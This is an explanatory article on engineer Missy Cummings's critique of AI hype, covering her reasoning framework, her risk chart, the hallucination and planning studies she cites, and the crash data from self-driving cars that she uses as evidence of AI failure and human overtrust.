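# Missy Cummings's criticism of AI hype and existential-risk framing

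## Who Missy Cummings is and what she argues

Mary "Missy" Cummings (born 1966) is an American engineer who studies how people work with automated machines. She flew jets for the US Navy, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Duke University, and from 2021 to 2023 advised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates road vehicle safety. She is now a professor at George Mason University in Virginia. For years her public criticism focused mainly on self-driving cars. Since 2023 she has made the same criticism of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content using statistical patterns learned from its training data. She argues that companies and commentators credit these systems with abilities they lack, and that warnings about machines outsmarting humanity draw attention away from failures that already hurt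 people.

### From the cockpit to the laboratory

Cummings graduated from the Naval Academy in 1988 and served as an officer and pilot until 1999. After the military opened combat flying to women in 1993, she became one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots and flew the F/A-18 Hornet. In George Mason University's January 2023 podcast *Missy Cummings*, she told the university's president, Gregory Washington, that the Hornet took off from aircraft carriers under computer control and that pilots had to show everyone on the ship they were touching nothing. Pilots who took hold of the controls could set off swings that grew with each attempt to correct them, and many died that way. By the late 1990s the computers also landed the planes better than the pilots did. All this unnerved Cummings and made her wonder whether she belonged in academic work instead.

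So her starting point was a machine that did the job better than she could. What troubled her was the join between the machine and the person. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, she said that many people she knew were dying because of bad human-machine interaction, and that this pushed her to study the problem formally. (Her male colleagues' refusal to accept her on the team was the other reason she left.)

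Two stories from the podcast show what she means. A pilot she calls Spider was flying back from a live mission with real missiles aboard when he and his commanding officer staged a mock dogfight. Spider forgot to switch his weapons to simulation. When he maneuvered into position, the word "shoot" lit up in gigantic letters on his display, and he fired a heat-seeking missile at his commander. It ran out of fuel just short of the other jet. Cummings says the military began to ask whether such a compelling cue made pilots react as if they were in a video game. Her other story is about the Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco. She says the automation was not working that day, and the several pilots in the cockpit had lost the skill to fly without it. She concludes that either the machine must do the job all the time with very high reliability, or the person has to keep practicing it.

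Cummings earned a doctorate in systems engineering at the University of Virginia in 2004. She then spent about ten years at MIT, working largely on drones, before moving to Duke, where she directed the Humans and Autonomy Lab. She found that drone operators sat for hours looking for anything to relieve the boredom. Air Force pilots resented losing their role in flying, so the service let them take off and land drones by remote control, although the automation did both better. This was an expensive mistake because network delays added to the half second a person needs to react. Cummings told the Carnegie Council that such problems appear first in aviation and a few years later in cars.

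Her field separates automation from autonomy, though she admits the boundary is not sharp. A thermostat that turns on the heat below a set temperature is automated, because it follows a clear rule. It would be autonomous if it guessed when to turn on the heat from the time of day, the owner's routine and whether the owner was wearing a sweater. A wrong guess about the heating does little harm, but if a car guesses wrong about whether the thing ahead is a pedestrian, it can kill someone. The difference helps explain her remark to Washington that she would fly in an aircraft her students had programmed but would never get into their self-driving car.

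Cummings worked at NHTSA from October 2021 to January 2023, reviewing the reports of crashes that happened with a car's automation switched on. She then joined George Mason, just as the public debate about AI was moving to a different subject.

### The debate of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon people with no technical background were using a large language model, a generative AI system trained to predict text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to "pause giant AI experiments". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the letter's central worry, that humanity might "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May 2023 several hundred well-known figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk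 of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Both documents concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They draw on the idea of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Cummings had already accused the Future of Life Institute, in the 2021 interview, of skipping over the problems of AI then in use, and she feared that governments and research funders would do the same. Her view of the technology also predates ChatGPT. She based it on neural networks, programs that learn weighted connections from examples, and especially on those that interpret camera images in cars. She later extended it to language models.

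Her main statements since then are these:

- January 2023: in the podcast she told Washington that artificial intelligence "is artificial and not intelligent", and that language models are dangerous because they are good enough to approximate language.
- July 2023: in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay for an engineering magazine, she drew five lessons from automated driving for the regulation of AI in general.
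- November 2024: she lectured at Elon University in North Carolina. Elon University's *Missy Cummings shows risks of unfettered AI in Voices of Discovery lecture* (2024) reports her view that nobody should let generative AI loose "without a human babysitter".
- 2025: NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, published her position paper. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, called for a moratorium on such uses until researchers can predict when the systems will make things up.
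- September 2026: she gave a radio interview about the AI industry's talk of slowing down. Chicago's Morning Answer's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies* (2026) has her calling it "the biggest grift" she had ever seen.

Two days after the radio station published its summary, *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (Dayen, 2026) raised that last suspicion too, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a financial interest in slowing down.

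### How the argument runs

In her IEEE Spectrum essay, Cummings argues that the software that steers a self-driving car is the same kind of system as the model behind ChatGPT. Each uses patterns in its training data to guess what should come next, which is a word for ChatGPT and a steering input for the car. She says neither understands the situation or its context.

This kind of guesswork fails in ways that are hard to foresee because no training set covers every case. Engineers call a system brittle when it fails under conditions that differ, even slightly, from those in its training. A car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved. A language model can give a different answer when the user only changes the order of the words. Generative AI also produces hallucinations, output that is wholly or partly fabricated but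 presented as fact. Cummings uses the same word when a car detects an object that isn't there, which can cause phantom braking, a sudden hard stop for no real obstacle. Using one word for both faults suggests a shared cause, but that needs its own evidence, since the two could be common and still largely unrelated.

Cummings argues that people trust the machines anyway, and this part of her argument has the longest history in her research. Overtrust means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. She told the Carnegie Council that automation "just has to be good enough" before people grow bored and hand over their authority. One form of overtrust is automation bias, in which a person follows an automated recommendation without checking it.

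Washington, an engineer himself, gave an example on the podcast. His Tesla has Autopilot, a form of driver assistance (features that steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver remains responsible). The car had slowed abruptly about a dozen times, sometimes for no reason he could see. He still turned Autopilot on when he wanted to reach into the glove box for a tissue, and he admitted that he drove faster with it on.

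Cummings concludes that regulators should act on the failures they can already observe. She is concerned with safety-critical systems, whose failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. In the essay, she asks agencies to define the conditions under which such systems may operate, issue permits accordingly, and stop deferring to industry where the risk is clear.

Some of these claims could be wrong without undermining the others. The claim about overtrust doesn't depend on any theory of what machines understand, and if people start to overtrust a system once it works fairly well, better AI could make the problem worse. A regulator can act on car crashes without holding any opinion about superintelligence. Her dismissal of superintelligence is easier to challenge because it relies heavily on her claim that a system which matches new situations against old data cannot cope with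 real novelty, however large it grows. If that claim is wrong, or true only of some systems, much of her case against the extinction warnings fails, but most of her case for regulating cars still holds.

### What she is in favor of

Cummings calls herself a "tech futurist" and says her job is to make technology work, not to stop it. In the George Mason University podcast, she praised automatic emergency braking, small delivery robots and drones that follow elephants to protect them from poachers. She wanted warehouse packing automated as quickly as possible because the work is dull and injures people. She added mining and ship loading, under human supervision, when she spoke to Elon University's audience. In the 2025 paper, Cummings lists translation, back-office tasks and brainstorming among the benefits of generative AI.

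Cummings also accepts some uses of AI in weapons. In 2021 she argued that a weapon guided by image recognition could strike a fixed, well-photographed building with fewer mistakes than a pilot under fire, which would make it the more ethical choice. She imagined a check that would divert the weapon if it detected children near the target. But she did not expect that, in her lifetime, AI would be fit to decide whether to fire at moving targets.

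In the IEEE Spectrum essay, Cummings called it irresponsible to demand a ban, or even a pause, on AI. Two years later she demanded a moratorium herself, but only on the use of generative AI in weapons and all other safety-critical systems, a broader scope than the paper's title implies.

She also tends to claim more when she speaks than when she writes. At Elon she said that people can't trust anything a large language model writes. Taken literally, that would rule out the translation and office work she accepted a year later. Her written claim, that nobody should rely on generative AI where a mistake could kill someone, is much easier to defend and fairer to test.

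### Her interests, and the charge of bias

In the 2025 paper, Cummings discloses that the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, partly supported the work. She also discloses that when the conference accepted the paper, she was an adviser to the privacy and civil liberties committee of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the military. Neither connection gives her an obvious reason to want generative AI kept out of weapons, and if anything they give her a reason to want the opposite. She has a more direct interest in what she recommends, which is a well-funded national program on hallucinations and a new science of AI testing and certification, because her own research group would be a natural candidate for the money. Academics often recommend more of the work they do, and her recommendation may still be right.

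Cummings's older ties to Veoneer, an automotive technology company, caused more trouble. She sat on its board from 2018 until October 2021, when she resigned and sold all her shares before starting at NHTSA.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, criticized the appointment. Tesla supporters called her biased because of her earlier comments about the company's cars, and some sent death threats. Cummings told the Carnegie Council that year that she was getting a flood of anonymous complaints at work, had temporarily shut down her Twitter account, and was considering personal security. Her theory, as she called it, was that people who owned Tesla stock were trying to protect its price.

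Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, defended the choice of Cummings, and NHTSA said it looked forward to using her experience. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, suspected that the criticism of Cummings was a calculated attempt to distract from the real safety issues. Even so, in January 2022 NHTSA required Cummings to recuse herself from anything involving Tesla.

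Cummings responded a year later in the George Mason University podcast, when Washington brought up a video titled "Missy Cummings wants to destroy Tesla". She called the title an overstatement. She thought Teslas were great cars that protected people well in a crash, and she loved being able to buy one without a dealer. She objected to hands-free driver assistance from any manufacturer, naming Ford and General Motors along with Tesla. She thought part of the hostility came from her being an assertive woman in technology.

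The charge of bias is strongest against her choice of examples. Cummings told the Carnegie Council that she used Tesla so often because it had the most advanced cars and also the most egregious cases of bad autonomy in public hands, and a reader may reasonably wonder how a different selection would look. The charge is much weaker against her figures from the crash reports that companies must file under federal rules, because other researchers can count those themselves.

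## Why she says generative AI cannot be trusted with people's safety

Cummings made her technical case most fully in the 2025 conference paper on weapons. She first divides AI into two families. Symbolic AI follows rules written by programmers, and she calls it deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Connectionist AI, her term for neural networks, includes generative AI. She says the output of neural networks differs on every run, even with the same input.

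A language model by itself only answers prompts. Before it can fly a drone or issue a refund, someone has to build it into an agentic system, which carries out tasks toward a goal without human guidance. Cummings therefore asks what kinds of reasoning such a system needs and which of them machines have mastered.

### Four levels of reasoning

Her framework has four levels (skill, rule, knowledge and expertise), and each depends on the ones below it. A drone's basic skill is staying balanced in the air, which an autopilot does with sensors and feedback loops. Once the drone can do that, it can follow rules, such as staying inside a set area and taking pictures there. More can go wrong at this level, because clouds may hide the ground.

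A system needs knowledge-based reasoning when no stored rule fits and it has to form its own plan from incomplete information. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and delays in the remote link kept its human supervisors from stepping in. Cummings says a drone capable of knowledge-based reasoning would have changed course, altitude or speed. She also imagines a drone that labels a truck as a tank with high confidence, a mistake that may not matter on a reconnaissance flight but would on a bombing run.

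Cummings illustrates expertise with an example from the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis had put up a sign in English labeling a plant a baby milk factory. The United States called the sign a ruse and bombed the plant as a biological weapons facility, and people still argue over who was right. Whoever decided to bomb it had to consider whether the plant had ever produced milk, whether someone could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

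Cummings says uncertainty grows as the world departs from the system's estimate of it. Skills involve the least uncertainty; an autopilot, for example, can measure and correct a tilt. Rules involve more, because a situation can arise that the rule's author never thought of. At the level of expertise, some of the facts that matter may be unknowable. Cummings says today's drones handle skills and rules very reliably without generative AI, but none can manage knowledge or expertise, which is why people supervise them.

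Some developers want to fill that gap with a language model used as a "plug-and-play brain proxy". Cummings objects that hallucination makes the uncertainty worse. A supervisor would have to judge an unclear scene and also wonder whether the system had made up part of its report. Frequent false reports under time pressure would overload the supervisor, and Cummings expects automation bias to follow.

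### The risk chart

Cummings plots AI systems on a chart. The vertical axis shows safety-criticality, the likelihood that a malfunction would severely injure or kill someone. The horizontal axis shows non-determinism, the likelihood that the same input gives a different answer. She treats the lower half of the chart as negligible risk, the upper left as moderate and the upper right as significant.

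Robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom whether they move in neat rows or wander. A video game that tracks the player's body is far to the right but just as harmless. Software that estimates moods spans the middle, because a car can safely be wrong about whether its driver is tired, while a therapy chatbot that is wrong about a patient can do serious harm. Self-driving cars are near the top right, and only generative AI in weapons ranks above them.

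At Elon she also warned against letting generative AI write patient summaries. According to Elon University's report, she reasoned that the technology tends toward averages and can describe someone with individual conditions as an average patient. Her chart has no point for such summaries, but they belong near language models that transcribe medical conversations, which she places in the high-risk zone. Summaries would be far to the right because a language model writes them, and above the middle because a doctor may prescribe from them. How far above depends on the doctor, since one who knows the patient may notice a missing allergy, while a night-shift doctor who has never met the patient needs the summary more and is less likely to catch the error.

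### Where her figures come from

Cummings supports her view of language models with low scores, most of them for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The best known is a success rate of about 12% in planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles about stacking blocks and delivering packages. They counted a plan as correct only if every step was possible and the plan reached the goal. With one worked example in plain English, GPT-4 solved 34% of the ordinary block puzzles and 14% of the delivery puzzles. It solved only 2% of the block puzzles when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with random strings. Human volunteers did much better than GPT-4 on the ordinary block puzzles.

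Cummings introduces planning as a task in which unexpected events may force a change of goal, but Valmeekam and colleagues set these puzzles in a fully described world where every action had a known effect. GPT-4 was therefore failing at something easier than knowledge-based reasoning. She also says it reached only 12% without significant human intervention, but the help in this study came from software. One program repaired GPT-4's plans, and another pointed out the errors so that the model could try again.

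Her figures for route planning come from Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*. They made 496 small maps out of text symbols and asked GPT-4 for directions from a house to an office. Its directions reached the office on 10.3% of the maps when it was told not to draw anything, and on 14.7% when it was told to redraw the map after each step. Cummings attributes the gain to "visualizing grid tiling", but tiling was a separate puzzle about fitting shapes into a rectangle, on which the redrawing instruction raised GPT-4's score from 47% to 64%.

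The hallucination rates measure different things. The 28.6% for "scientific writing" comes from *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, in which Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to find studies of a common shoulder problem. Of the 119 references from GPT-4, 34 had at least two errors among the title, first author and year. The figure is a rate of bad references and doesn't measure how many sentences in a scientific text would be false.

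The 58% figure for law is the rate at which ChatGPT 4 gave false answers to direct questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked questions such as whether a case existed and how it related to another one. They were testing what the models had retained about case law, so Cummings's term "legal analyses" slightly overstates the task.

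She takes the range of 33 to 79% from OpenAI's (2025) system card, a report on capabilities and safety, for its models o3 and o4-mini. The low end is o3's rate on questions about people, and the high end is o4-mini's rate on short factual questions. OpenAI says both tests "aim to elicit hallucinations", so neither measures how often the models err in everyday use. On the questions about people, o3 answered more correctly than its predecessor o1 (59% against 47%) but also hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 16%). The models presumably declined to answer the rest, which was 37% of the questions for o1 and only 8% for o3, so the hallucination rate partly measures how readily a model guesses.

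Cummings relied on GPT-4 because it was the newest model with many published studies of its reasoning, and she doesn't count preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Excluding preprints keeps out some poor work, but models now change faster than journals publish, so her evidence was bound to describe an older generation of models. She made an exception for the OpenAI figures, which come from the company's own report.

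### Can it reason?

The planning result is now the most outdated. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks, some with 477 blocks, where Valmeekam and colleagues had used at most five. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best specialized planning program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on small puzzles much like the ones that produced the 12% result.

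Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test with random strings for names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. In four of the eight types of puzzle, it often recognized a familiar game from the structure alone, so memory may have helped. It never did so in the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks there than with the original names, which matching familiar words can't explain.

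Mathematics is even harder to explain as a replay of training data. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies enough, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, no smaller than 1 divided by some fixed power of d. If the conjecture is true, then on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

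In November 2026 a startup, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model. The proof shows that the influence is at least roughly 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that experts and graduate students had built research programs around the problem. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted the proof, and human specialists have since understood it. It could not have been in any training set, since nobody had proved the conjecture before. By November 25, Aaronson (2026) was writing that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, "already feels like last week's news".

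Mathematical proofs don't involve the uncertainty of war, though, so a supporter of Cummings could fairly say that mathematics tells us little about drones. Medical diagnosis is closer to her knowledge level because the doctor starts with a few symptoms and must decide what to find out next. Her paper cites GPT-4 scores of 43 to 68% on complex eye cases, where trainee doctors did far better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented a system that imitates a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests step by step. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard published cases. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the physicians' scores as 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

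However, the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and didn't establish what would happen to patients. Even so, the system chose what to ask while the answer was uncertain, which Cummings had said generative AI couldn't do.

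Elon University summarized her lecture as "Generative AI has no reasoning", which is therefore wrong as a general statement in late 2026. Cummings is more careful in the paper, where she writes that language models can approximate human reasoning but can't do it consistently and predictably. That claim is more defensible, but only because it is mostly about reliability. Expertise remains untested, since nobody has a verified answer to the baby milk factory example against which to judge a model's response.

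### Does it fail unpredictably?

Chatbots still hallucinate, though the recent rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 28.6%. In October 2026, *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* reported a check of 432 chatbot answers about heart failure against medical guidelines. Reviewers found hallucinations in 40 of them, with rates from 5.6% for DeepSeek to 14.8% for Perplexity. The same month, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reported that every tool in its test except OpenEvidence, a specialized medical service, invented citations, usually from the first reply.

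The same kind of technology can prove a famous conjecture and still invent a citation, partly because proofs can be checked automatically. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step, and Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a program that threw out the invalid ones, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of their 360 tasks. Without such a check, a model can produce bad text alongside good reasoning. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, Aaronson (2026) quoted the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on a paper that proved a conjecture she had worked on for years. Lean had accepted the proof, but she found the paper almost unreadable and its citations often irrelevant. A drone that mistakes a truck for a tank has no checker like Lean to correct it.

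Cummings partly misdescribes where the unpredictability comes from. A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, and its output need not change from run to run. A language model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a score z. Software then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(z/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. As τ approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring option approaches 1 and the randomness disappears. Dahl and colleagues note that some variation can remain in practice because of how companies run their models. But Valmeekam and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make GPT-4 deterministic, so her 12% figure comes from a model that should have given the same answer each time. At Elon she said only that you "could get a different answer", which is right for most chatbots.

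The slip affects her chart. If the horizontal axis measured only repeatability, an engineer could move a weapon to the safer side by setting the temperature to zero, even if the weapon still made the same mistake every time. Brittleness is the bigger danger, and it remains even when the software is perfectly repeatable. Cummings mentions that the axis could use numerical estimates of uncertainty instead, which would be an improvement.

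She also writes, incorrectly, that generative adversarial networks, which researchers introduced in 2014, enabled the development of transformers, the design behind today's language models. Adversarial networks are trained in pairs, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text, building on earlier translation work. Cummings uses the 2014 date to show haste, contrasting the 30 years of development military drones had before deployment with the six years generative AI took to go from first paper to commercial product. Counting from 2017 would shorten the six years to three, which would strengthen her point.

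Cummings thinks it is impossible to end hallucinations, but she wants to know which conditions make them likely. She suggests that if shadows made a car hallucinate more often in tunnels, brighter headlights might help. Researchers have already identified some of these conditions for language models. Dahl and colleagues found fewer errors about prominent cases than obscure ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces the errors to ordinary statistical mistakes in training, and argues that they persist because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Different scoring could teach models to admit uncertainty more often.

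Other researchers try to detect individual hallucinations. Cummings cites one method, semantic entropy, which involves asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. It works poorly when the model repeats the same error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes newer work, including HalluGuard, which scores the risk from training data and the risk from faulty reasoning separately. Hallucinations are therefore partly predictable. But a safety engineer has to guarantee how often dangerous errors will get through on a road or in a hospital ward, and a warning score for one answer falls far short of that.

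Others share Cummings's concern. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that existing methods for approving software in safety systems "may not be adequate for generative AI components". Alexander (2026), of the University of York, writes in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that letting generative AI directly control medical treatment or a car could be extremely dangerous, because it comes with almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software relies on. Alexander asks for less when the technology summarises medical results, but still says users should work out the likely failures beforehand, build checks around the tool and monitor it in use.

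## What self-driving cars show about AI failure and overtrust

Cummings uses self-driving cars as evidence because their failures are public. Cummings (2026) points out in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* that militaries don't disclose the faults of their AI. NHTSA, by contrast, requires companies to report crashes that happen on public roads with a car's automation switched on. A self-driving car's software also links perception, decision and braking, so a wrong guess about the road can cause an incident at a known time and place, often with a witness.

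### Five lessons and a bus

Cummings begins her 2023 essay in IEEE Spectrum by disputing the claim that human drivers cause 94% of accidents, which promoters of self-driving cars often use to argue that removing the driver should remove most accidents. NHTSA, which published the figure, described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain that might include poor lighting or bad road design. Her first lesson is that automation replaces the driver's mistakes with the programmer's. One of her examples is a self-driving TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in April 2022 because of faulty software. Such errors stay hidden until the wrong conditions arise, and she considers them harder to guard against than a driver's mistakes. The essay doesn't mention that a company can correct the same software error in every truck it runs, which is an advantage of software.

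She next argues that nobody can foresee all the ways AI will fail, citing phantom braking as an example. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely. Cummings says the cause is still unknown, though shadows and low sun are suspected.

Her third lesson, that a probability estimate cannot replace judgment, comes from a Cruise robotaxi crash in June 2022. The robotaxi began a left turn along a workable path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius drove straight into it, and people in both cars were hurt. A better estimate would also have prevented the crash, so the crash is weak evidence that estimates can never replace judgment.

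Cummings also warns that failures spread through the wider system. Self-driving cars stop when they can't resolve uncertainty, which is usually sensible for one car. But when about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote operations center, they caused a huge traffic jam and trapped another driver among them.

The remaining lesson is that AI needs maintenance. Cummings bases it on a March 2023 crash in which a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with two rigid sections joined by a flexible middle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder), and experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible. The lidar detected the bus correctly, but the software also had a model that estimated where the back of the bus should be from the dimensions of an ordinary one. When the two disagreed, the software kept the estimate and rejected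 the lidar measurement, so the car drove into the rear of the bus.

Cummings doesn't explain why the software gave its prediction more weight than the lidar data. A likely reason is that sensors also pick up stray reflections, and a car that braked for every one would be unusable. Tracking software therefore commonly compares each reading with a predicted value and treats a large mismatch as noise. If that happened here, a filter that normally prevents phantom braking discarded readings of a real obstacle. Engineers can't simply loosen such a filter, because the car would then brake more often for things that aren't there.

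She presents the crash as a case of model drift, in which the world changes and the model no longer matches it. But she gives no indication that the city's buses had changed since Cruise built its model. The mismatch was probably there from the start, so the crash is a better argument for testing than for maintenance.

Construction zones illustrate the maintenance lesson better, and Cummings had listed them among the things that models must be updated to handle. In November 2026, California called the robotaxis of Waymo, Cruise's former rival, an "imminent hazard" and took them off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

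### Counting the crashes

Single incidents can't show how common a fault is. In 2024 Cummings and her colleague Bauchwitz published an analysis of more than 200 crashes in California between December 2021 and November 2023. They used the reports that Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had to file with NHTSA, and sorted the crashes by what had gone wrong. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), written for truckers, describes the results.

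About 10% of the crashes happened because the car failed to detect something real. Nearly a third followed unexpected actions by other people. For example, a self-driving car might see someone backing out of a driveway and neither slow down nor honk. Bad driving by the other person was the main factor in this group, but in many cases a competent human would have anticipated the mistake. Another 7% came from planning errors, such as choosing an unsafe path around a bicycle.

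Cummings has given two different figures for false detections. In the 2025 weapons paper, she says they caused twice as many crashes as missed detections did, which would be about 20%, though she says the exact number is unknown. In 2026 she puts "possible false detections" at 50%. The larger figure appears to count every crash in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. Some of the self-driving cars must have stopped for a red light or a pedestrian, so the 50% is better read as an upper limit on phantom braking in her sample.

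Rear-end crashes also make up a lower share of larger collections of reports. NHTSA (2026) puts it at 31% of 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with automated driving systems, though some of those happened while a person was driving. Alam, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 970 California reports from 2014 to March 2026. The largest group, 27%, was rear-end crashes in which the self-driving car had stopped.

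Cummings compares her 50% with about 30% for human drivers, and in the 2023 essay she wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human "rate" of rear-end collisions. But these percentages measure the share of crashes that are rear-end collisions, not how often those collisions happen. If a car stops hitting other things, most of its remaining crashes will be other people hitting it, so the share of rear-end crashes will rise even if their number falls.

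*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives figures that show this happening. The paper, by researchers who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. It leaves out freeways and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

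| | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, per million miles | 4.06 | 1.28 |
| Hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash, per million miles | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Hit from behind, as a share of all crashes | 11% | 20% |

The share for Waymo is almost double the human one, much as Cummings says. The rate per mile is 40% lower, but Waymo had only 13 such crashes, and the uncertainty is just large enough that there may be no difference. Phantom braking could still explain why Waymo's advantage is smaller here than elsewhere, but so could the fact that even a perfect driver can't control the car behind.

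Crash reports without mileage can reveal a new kind of failure, as they did with phantom braking, but not whether a company's cars crash often. Tesla accounted for 84% of the more than 2,000 crashes that all companies had reported by early 2025, but without mileage that share is little evidence of how dangerous its cars are.

Lumping companies together also hides differences in their safety records. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than its human benchmark and Cruise much more often, though both had driven few miles. Cummings knew about the difference. George Mason University's *NPR* (2024) quotes her as saying that when people in her field discussed who would have the worst accident, "everyone knew it was going to be Cruise."

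Her study estimated crashes per 100 million miles at about 1,000 for Waymo, up to 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox, compared with nearly 1,400 for drivers working for services such as Uber and 224 for ordinary drivers, according to Land Line. Cummings considered the comparison statistically unsound because the fleets had driven so little, but she said Waymo was "at best" on par with the Uber drivers. The crash counts also aren't directly comparable, because companies then had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary person to call the police.

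### When people stop watching

Most automated cars on the road still have a human driver who is responsible for the car, and Cummings worries that these drivers trust the automation too much. She has found that people using driver assistance take their hands off the wheel and speed, and that their crashes cause more severe injuries. When the car makes a mistake, it is going faster and its bored driver isn't ready. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also describes supervision as monotonous and reports that many drivers trust the technology too much.

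Two crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, fit the pattern. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed, and someone died. Ford's system requires the driver to keep watching the road.

The injury finding is less conclusive than it sounds because people tend to use these features on fast roads, where any crash is likely to be worse, and the federal database has no mileage data to correct for this. Measuring how much harm overtrust adds would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads, with the feature on and off.

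Robotaxis have no driver, but remote workers help when a car can't handle a situation. Depending on the company, they interpret the scene for the car or take over the controls. These workers can easily develop automation bias if the car is nearly always right, they can see the street only through its sensors, and traffic is waiting.

Cummings was studying automation bias in urgent decisions by 2004, well before robotaxis. Evidence from the offices where remote workers assist robotaxis is harder to find. Teoh and colleagues complain that the federal data don't distinguish remote workers who steer from those who only give advice.

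The best-known robotaxi accident exposed a different weakness in remote supervision. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over to the curb. She spent almost a year in the hospital. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) finds that the car began to pull over almost immediately, before remote staff had time to assess the situation, so they had no recommendation to approve.

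Cummings says the car predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead and even sped up, then "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the seven-second prediction, since software normally has to follow moving objects over time to predict a collision. More plausibly, the car lost track of her when she disappeared from its sensors, and it was not programmed to account for the possibility that a person who vanishes after an impact may be under the car.

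### Waymo's record

Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, while Waymo kept growing. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles each quarter. That is about as many as Teoh and colleagues had for their four-year comparison. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026.

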